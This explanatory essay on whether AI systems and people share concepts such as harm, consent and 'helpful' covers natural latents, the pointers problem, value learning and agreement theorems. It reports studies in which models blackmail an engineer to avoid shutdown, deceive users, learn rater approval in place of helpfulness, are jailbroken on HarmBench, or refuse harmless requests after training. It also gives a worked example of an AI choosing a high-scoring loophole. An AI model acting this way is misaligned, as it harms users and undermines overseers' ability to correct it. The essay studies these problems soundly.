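**Trees.** Any branch with a few leaves is enough to identify an oak. "Tree" is a little fuzzier than "oak", because many unrelated plants evolved trunks separately, and a leaf may not show whether it came from a tree or a shrub. These borderline cases rarely matter to people who want to protect a forest.

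**Pain.** Suppose half the patients on a ward are in pain, and one in ten of those hides it completely. A nurse watches each patient during two separate hours. If either hour shows whether a patient displays pain, and the hours have nothing else in common, then the display of pain is a natural latent between them. The pain itself is not, because one in eleven of the patients who seem comfortable is in pain, and watching them for longer doesn't show which. The theorem therefore guarantees that another learner's model contains the display of pain, but not that it contains the pain itself. This is another case of the pointers problem.

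Other kinds of evidence help. A scan may show a broken wrist, and an anaesthetic changes the pain without changing the injury. Identifiability theorems need this kind of variety. How long the pain lasts also matters. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if part of a system's state persists while the rest gets scrambled, the persistent part should be a natural latent between earlier and later states. Chronic pain may meet this condition, but a ten-minute headache does not, because an observer would find no trace of it the next day.

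**Consent.** Suppose a patient who agrees to an operation gives valid consent only if they understood it and were free to refuse. Each condition holds for 80% of patients, independently of the other. A learner starts with 0.94 bits of uncertainty about consent, and finding out whether one condition holds leaves 0.58 bits on average, so consent is far from redundant. Because the two conditions are independent, there is also no correlation between them for a latent to explain. A learner could predict both as well as possible without any concept of consent.

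People's reactions change this. If patients complain afterwards exactly when one of the conditions for consent was not met, consent is an exact natural latent between the circumstances of the operation and the complaints. Either is enough to establish whether the patient consented, and consent accounts for everything the two share. A learner may therefore need the concept mainly because people care about consent and act on that concern. Where patients are too frightened to complain, complaints no longer establish whether they consented, and the guarantee fails.

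**Fairness.** Two gardeners earn £120 between them. The first worked three hours and lives alone, while the second worked one hour and supports a household of three. An equal split gives the first gardener £60, a split by hours gives £90, and a split by need gives £30. If both gardeners keep full records of the job, either set shows which standard a payment meets, so each standard is redundant across the two sets, but no record shows which standard is fair.

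People often explain fairness as treating like cases alike, which requires judging which cases are alike. Exchangeability requires the same judgement, and de Finetti's two insurers had no neutral way to settle it. A person and an AI could agree on how many people would approve of each split and still disagree about which split was fair, as they could with the ratings of harm.

A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* adds that words like "honesty" have a value judgement built in. People hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest, perhaps partly because they approve of it. If "consent" and "fairness" work the same way, an AI would have to predict people's approval as well as the facts to use these words as people do.

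### Whether moral concepts converge

"Good" is the most general concept of this kind, and people disagree about how widely learners would share it. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that human moral instincts are adaptations for intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures would share the idea of good, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not.

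An AI could still learn the human concept by studying people. Nobody would work out football's offside rule from physics, but anyone predicting what happens in a match has to learn it. Similarly, a model trained on human text needs some representation of what people call good to predict what they write. This is a much weaker form of convergence, because it would happen whether or not the human concept is the right one.

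In a 2026 *Dialogue* on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI safety researcher known as davidad says that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models grasped what good is instead of merely mirroring human values. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither people nor models have discovered any such abstraction. Alfour expects that a real one would bring a standard definition and solve whole classes of moral problems, much as calculus did for areas and volumes. Yet models give contradictory moral answers depending on how one asks. In reply, davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will be gone by 2032.

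The evidence for davidad's view is thin so far. It comes largely from long conversations with models, and davidad says no question-and-answer benchmark captures the concept. Alfour objects that people adapt to whatever they talk to for hours, and that those who get nothing intelligible from a model stop using it. Models trained on human feedback would also tend to sound morally sensible whether or not a natural concept of good exists.

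*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a separate conversation between Vals and davidad, discusses which values independent minds would share. davidad expects them to agree on principles of non-coercion and compassion, but not on "one man, one vote", because it is hard in general to say what counts as one individual. For example, it is unclear how many votes an AI should get if it copies itself a thousand times before an election. If davidad is right, independent minds would be more likely to share part of the idea behind consent than the idea of fairness behind "one man, one vote". But davidad also considers it crucial that today's models were trained on human literature before they began to optimise for goals, and cites AlphaZero as proof that a system can acquire strategic skill without any morality. Today's models are therefore weak evidence about minds that learn from scratch.

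Many moral systems may also fit the world equally well. Someone who judges acts by their consequences and someone who judges them by rules can agree about every observable fact, including what the other will say next. More data would then not settle their dispute, and two capable learners could end up on different sides of it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why the answer matters. If good is a natural abstraction, capable models trained on human data should come close to it, so giving them more responsibility is less dangerous. If human and AI concepts of good match only under a narrow range of conditions, they could agree in almost every conversation and still diverge once a powerful system optimises hard for its version, as happened with the apple and the toaster. The post's author doesn't know which is true.

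### Having a concept and caring about it

An AI could understand what people mean by "good" without wanting to be good. Similarly, a con artist needs an accurate concept of trust. Another reader of the same post makes this point about humans, saying that instincts determine what motivates them and concepts determine how they categorise the world. People have concepts of both selfishness and altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic.

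*Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes pursuing what people value from merely keeping track of "quoted human concepts". An AI might have a variable for what people call harm and use it only to predict their complaints. The convergence theorems apply equally to an AI that does this and to one that tries to prevent harm, because the theorems concern only what a model contains.

Even davidad accepts that models often deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in exams. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was more pessimistic about whether a system would pursue human values than about whether it would learn the concepts behind them. If a system did have a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would lead it to pursue them, and put the chance of both happening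 at about 10%. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and a system may do better in training by modelling the people who give the feedback. These were one researcher's guesses in 2020, but they suggest that a shared concept might solve only a small part of the problem.

Tests can also overstate how well a model grasps a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exam designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A student who correctly answers twenty questions about consent probably understands it, because human misunderstandings would show up somewhere in the answers. A model might answer all twenty correctly and still misunderstand consent in a way that people don't.

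### When the theory changes

So far the person and the AI have agreed about how the world behaves. But people also value things they understand through theories that turn out to be wrong, and an AI with a better theory then has to decide what those people wanted.

Sometimes little is lost when a new theory replaces an old one. People valued water long before chemists worked out that it was H₂O. Samples from a river and a well had the same boiling point and quenched thirst equally well, and the new theory predicts this too. Any natural latent over those samples must therefore be a function of the new theory's latents, so someone who wanted water for a village could still want it. The discovery did raise new questions, such as whether heavy water counts as water. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and looks like ordinary water, but it would eventually poison someone who drank nothing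 else. The old concept left the question open, but the purpose of the village's supply rules heavy water out.

A harder case for de Blanc is an AI that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If programmers replace its model with a quantum one, the new model may not include atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. The natural latent theorem partly solves this problem. Temperature is nearly a natural latent, so the quantum model must determine it at least approximately, but someone still has to find the translation between the two models.

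To find one automatically, de Blanc looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back. If the maps are good, either model can simulate the other. For example, the AI can translate a new state into an old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, then translate the result back and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both maps to minimise the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

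In de Blanc's example, an AI wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best maps found in ten searches match each end with the same end of the old corridor, and the second and fourth new positions with the second and third old ones. The new middle position corresponds to either of the old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other position has a value of 0, so the AI still goes to the right-hand end.

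This is an easy case because the AI can detect when it has reached an end. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. It is less clear that the programmers wanted this. The method is also impractical for large models, and de Blanc presents it as a starting point.

No translation of this kind will help if the thing someone values doesn't exist. *The Pointers Problem* raises the question of what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Ben hears creaks in the hall and the attic on some nights and thinks his grandmother's ghost is restless, while an AI attributes the same creaks to the wind. Ben and the AI make the same predictions about the creaks, and the noise in either place is enough to show whether it is a restless night for Ben or a windy one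 for the AI. If nothing else connects the noises in the two places, the ghost's mood is a natural latent over the creaks, and the wind is the matching variable in the AI's model. Translating the ghost's mood as the wind is faithful by the theorem's standard, but an AI that used this translation to calm the ghost would shut the windows, whereas Ben wanted his grandmother to be at peace.

Ben also leaves out food for her every week. If he learns that there are no ghosts, he might stop, or he might keep doing it to honour her memory or to please his family. His past behaviour fits all three possibilities because they all led to the same actions while he believed in the ghost. He may not know which he would endorse on reflection, so an AI couldn't settle the question just by modelling his current beliefs more accurately.

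The theorem still covers much of what Ben cares about, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observables in question. Ben and the AI might expect different things from a séance but agree about how his relatives will behave at dinner, so any natural latents over that behaviour would still translate.

Where their predictions differ, this guarantee doesn't apply, and the broken channel example showed that even a slight difference can matter. The program-length version of the theorem requires both learners to have the same data, but not to agree on forecasts. More shared data could bring Ben's forecasts into line with the AI's, provided their priors are compatible. He would then agree with the AI about the séance, but would still have to decide what to do about the food.

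## Directing an AI to the intended concept

An AI may have a concept that matches a human one but apply a different concept when someone asks for the matching one. People usually show an AI what they mean with examples, which often fit several concepts.

### Gavagai

Quine illustrated the problem by imagining a linguist who is studying an unknown language and sees a speaker point to a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position (*What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, 2026). The linguist may already have all these concepts and still not know which one the speaker intends.

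Developers have the same difficulty with "helpful". They often train a language model on the judgements of raters, who compare its answers and choose the more helpful one. These judgements fit the concept "helpful", but they fit "what raters approve of" at least as well. The two concepts differ because raters may approve of a wrong answer if it is flattering or hard to check.

### How many labels it takes

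Suppose a person and an AI share a list of K candidate concepts, and the AI considers each equally likely to be the one the person intends. The person correctly labels randomly chosen cases as fitting the intended concept or not. Suppose also that each rival concept matches the correct label in half of all cases. By Bayes' rule, a rival's probability drops to zero once it fails to match a label, and the remaining candidates stay equally likely. After n labels, (K − 1)/2ⁿ rivals remain on average.

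| Candidates on the shared list | Labels needed to leave fewer than 0.05 rivals on average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 |

Doubling the list requires only one more label, so a long list isn't a big problem. But the list can't include every possible concept, by the counting argument about children's words. If the intended concept is missing, more labels can at best lead the AI to the closest substitute.

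Real rivals are often much closer to the intended concept. If a rival differs from it in one case in 1,000, the person needs to label about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of including one where they differ. Someone who knows about the rival could choose such a case directly. If two concepts agree on every labelled case, the labels can't distinguish them, so an AI that initially assigns one of them three times the probability of the other will still do so after a million labels.

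Mistaken labels can lead an AI to learn what raters approve of instead of what is helpful. Suppose raters approve of a bad answer, or reject a good one, 2% of the time, and the AI can predict when. The AI initially considers "helpful" 100 times as likely as "what raters approve of" to be the intended concept. If raters meant "helpful" and made random mistakes 2% of the time, the probability of 100 labels with two mistakes in particular places would be 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 1 in 18,000. The approval concept predicts all 100 labels with certainty. After seeing them, the AI therefore considers approval about 180 times as likely as helpfulness, and further labels strengthen the error.

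One alternative is to rely less on human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, which suggests that the labels express a single coherent concept the model already has. The search must also check that the labels are logically consistent, because giving every case the same label would make the labels perfectly predictable. But "what raters approve of" is also a coherent concept, so coherence alone doesn't identify the concept people want.

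### Pictures and puzzles

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turns Quine's problem into a test for models that accept images. Each task shows one picture of an invented animal that fits a new concept and several pictures of animals that don't. A concept is a set of attributes, and an animal fits if it has them all.

Suppose the animal that fits the concept is cat-shaped, furry and spotted. The concept could be any one of these attributes, any two or all three, which makes seven candidates. If a furry, spotted animal of another shape doesn't fit, that rules out "furry", "spotted" and "furry and spotted". The four remaining candidates all require a cat shape, so a model can reject a dog-shaped animal before identifying the right candidate. It can't yet classify a cat-shaped animal with scales, because only some of the candidates require fur.

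When Ogata and colleagues told models that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90% and GPT-6.1 Terra 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The best open-weight model scored 67%. Even the two leading models did substantially worse without the hint, at least partly because several candidates then fit the examples and the benchmark accepts only one. The hint narrows the candidates to the short list the researchers had in mind.

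A model can also give the right answers while using an unintended concept. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2025 on puzzles about coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77% of the puzzles when the grids were written as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But the models' stated rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did.

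In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to pick the middle colour but used a rule about the frequencies and sizes of the numbers. Its answer happened to be right, so checking only the answer would not have shown that it used a different rule from the intended one.

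### Inferring values from behaviour

People also show what they want by what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how people's actions can mislead an AI that ignores how they understand a situation. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she thinks is locked. She goes to the restaurant, and an AI that assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

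An AI can avoid this mistake by inferring Alice's preference and her beliefs about the city together. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know about the building or not. Of the four combinations, she would go to the bakery only if she preferred it and knew about the building. After seeing her at the restaurant, the AI should therefore put the probability that she prefers the bakery at 1/3. If she later chooses a bakery that opens onto the street, the AI can conclude that she preferred the bakery all along and didn't know about the building.

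Rane and colleagues simulated similar journeys on three grids. When the traveller didn't know about the shortcuts and couldn't reach the preferred goal without them, a program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong, while a joint program that also inferred the traveller's understanding of the grid was right. Of 100 people who watched the journeys, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the others right. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and at 0.76 with the other program's, but each correlation was calculated from only four cases. The joint program also had an easy task, because the researchers had given it the two ways a traveller might understand the grid.

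Some values never show up in behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI infer these from the person's other values. For example, someone who cares about their grandchildren's health probably also cares about the air those grandchildren will breathe.

### Extending judgements to new cases

An AI that has learned people's judgements of some actions still has to extend them to others. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether an AI does this better if it judges similarity as people do. They collected people's moral ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A simple program learned from noisy versions of the ratings for 25 of these actions, then had to choose among the other 25. It predicted each action's rating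 from those of similar actions, using similarities from one of 20 language models.

The more closely a language model's similarities matched people's, the better the program's choices were, and the fewer immoral actions it took while learning. The results were similar for ratings of other values, including honesty and fairness. Difficulty was an exception, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which they scrambled some of the similarities. This made the program's choices worse, and with enough scrambling the program did worse than one that ignored similarity. This suggests that the match with people's similarities itself helped, and that the results weren't only due to some language models being better in every respect.

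Modern language models allow a more direct test. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 models internally arrange actions that people had classified into categories such as caring, harmful, fair and cheating. In 18 of the models, the average vectors for care and harm pointed in broadly similar rather than opposite directions.

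They then trained four models on the same 251,334 human judgements in two ways. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others, taught the models to reproduce 69–78% of new judgements but barely changed their internal arrangement of the actions. The other method adjusted the internal arrangement towards people's without training the models' answers, and raised the correlation between the two arrangements from about 0.05 to at most 0.28. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

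| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 21% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 6% | 1% |

Models trained on answers gave better moral judgements but were easier to trick, as we would expect if they had learned a concept that fits the labelled cases but fails on disguised ones. Some of the benefit of training on the internal arrangement may come from general caution, because the Qwen models trained this way also refused harmless requests more often. When Li and colleagues shuffled the judgements among the actions, this training still produced about a fifth of the improvement in Qwen3-8B.

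Developers' written descriptions of values are also a poor guide to what a model will learn. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how much this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated with these effects at only 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value correlated at 0.45, still well below the possible maximum of about 0.89. These internal similarities were much the same across the four base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models may therefore share ways of grouping values that people would not guess from the descriptions.

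### Teaching reasons

If the examples fit too many concepts, people can also explain why an example is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across three kinds of dilemma after different types of training.

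| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the AI in those conversations only gives advice and has no opportunity to misbehave. On a broader set of automated tests, this training also led to better results than training on refusals. One possible reason is that a refusal to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "don't take the bait in this kind of story", while a good explanation identifies what makes blackmail wrong. The quality of the answers mattered too, as misbehaviour rose to 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit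 its constitution.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the test. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

Two other findings show how training can teach the wrong concept. Kutasov and colleagues selected refusals with a preference model, which scores answers according to learned preferences, but this worked even less well than the refusals that left misbehaviour at 15%. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It may have partly learned how a character called Claude behaves,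 instead of how it should behave. Even after training on the constitution, models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

### Agreement through conversation

People and AIs can also try to settle their differences by talking. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest Bayesian learners with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows, and so on. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

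In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson worked out how long such learners need to talk. Suppose Ada and Ben take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, and want those estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. About 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however much they each know. To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need at most about 1,000 messages.

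The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate. After Ada announces her estimate, she expects Ben's new one to equal hers on average, because he now knows her estimate. The average square of his estimate therefore exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between them. While they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is at least δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so they can disagree this much at most 1/(δε²) times.

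People rarely behave like this. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they had a common prior, Alice should expect Bob to move to about 90% once he hears her estimate. A common prior would even give them the same probabilities for each possible meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Assuming a common prior therefore assumes away much of the difficulty of explaining a concept to an AI.

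*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops this assumption, which Nayebi considers unlikely to hold even between two people. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), gives bounds for N learners who must agree on M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. D is the number of possible states of the world that matter to an objective, and ν measures how far apart the learners' priors are. All the bounds omit constant factors.

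| Question | Bound |
|---|---|
| How much must learners communicate in the worst case? | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| How much if each bit has a limited effect on beliefs and they first construct a common prior? | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
| How much is always enough for ideal learners? | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

For one person and one AI with ten objectives and an ε of 0.01, the general lower bound is about 270 bits, which is less than a line of text. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when there are a great many objectives or learners. For eight billion people, N², the square of the number of learners, is about 6 × 10¹⁹. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a short list.

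A large number of possible states, D, can be a problem even for two learners. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so a guarantee that requires D messages is useless in practice. Learners with limited computing power may need time that grows exponentially with D. They can also miss rare states where a mistake would do great harm, so Nayebi recommends concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety.

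These results assume that the learners are honest, that they share a finite set of states and that each knows which states the other can tell apart. They also assume that the learners evaluate the same function of those states. If the function is "harm", the learners can disagree about how much harm an action will cause, but not about what counts as harm in a given state. The theorems therefore apply only once the learners share the relevant concept. Until they do, a person's statements about harm are signals of uncertain meaning, like the inspectors' readings, and more of them may not bring the learners to agreement.

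### Optimising for a near miss

A small mismatch between concepts may hardly matter when an AI is describing the world, but it can matter a lot when the AI searches for the best action. Suppose an AI scores plans by its own concept of "helpful". For 9,999 of every 10,000 plans, the score equals the plan's true value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining plan is a loophole that scores 10 but has a true value of −100. The AI considers some random plans and picks the one with the highest score.

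| Plans considered | Chance of picking a loophole | Average true value | Average if reviewers stop 99% of loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −8.6 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | −100 | −1 |

A test on 1,000 random plans would find no loophole about 90% of the time, so the AI's concept would usually look perfect. But an AI that searched 100,000 plans would almost always choose a loophole. This depends on the loophole having an extreme score. If the AI's concept were never wrong by more than 0.01, the plan it scored highest would be at most 0.02 worse than the best plan it considered, however many there were.

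Planning further ahead can also magnify small errors. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss from misunderstanding how someone thinks their actions affect the world. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. If the mismatch in the probabilities is 0.01 and each step is worth at most 1, the limit is 9% of the largest possible total value when γ = 0.9, which corresponds to planning about ten steps ahead. It rises to 99% when γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead. These are worst cases, and a typical loss could be much smaller.

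### Approximate agreement with correction

People don't share exactly the same concepts either, and they cooperate by asking questions and correcting one another. An AI could do the same. As in Ogata and colleagues' picture test, it doesn't need to know which candidate concept is right when they all lead to the same action. When they lead to different actions, it could ask. In the loophole example, an AI whose candidates also included the true concept would notice that the highest-scoring plan had very different values under the two concepts.

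Corrections are also more informative than random labels, because people who review the plans an AI chooses see the cases where its concept is most likely to fail. Suppose the AI in the last row of the table abandons its faulty concept after reviewers stop one loophole. The expected loss before then is about 1, and a single good plan afterwards is worth nearly as much. People could then begin with a concept that was only roughly right, as long as they could survive and repair the occasional mistake.

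This approach requires an AI that is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Nayebi says his follow-up work identifies a small set of values that would make an AI corrigible, and which would be much easier to agree on than everything people care about.

Approximate agreement therefore seems sufficient when reviewers can recognise a bad plan in time to stop it or undo its effects. It is much less safe when the harm is permanent or hard to see. An AI can also misunderstand a correction, as it can any other example. When a reviewer rejects a harmful plan, the AI could learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid plans that reviewers would recognise as harmful.
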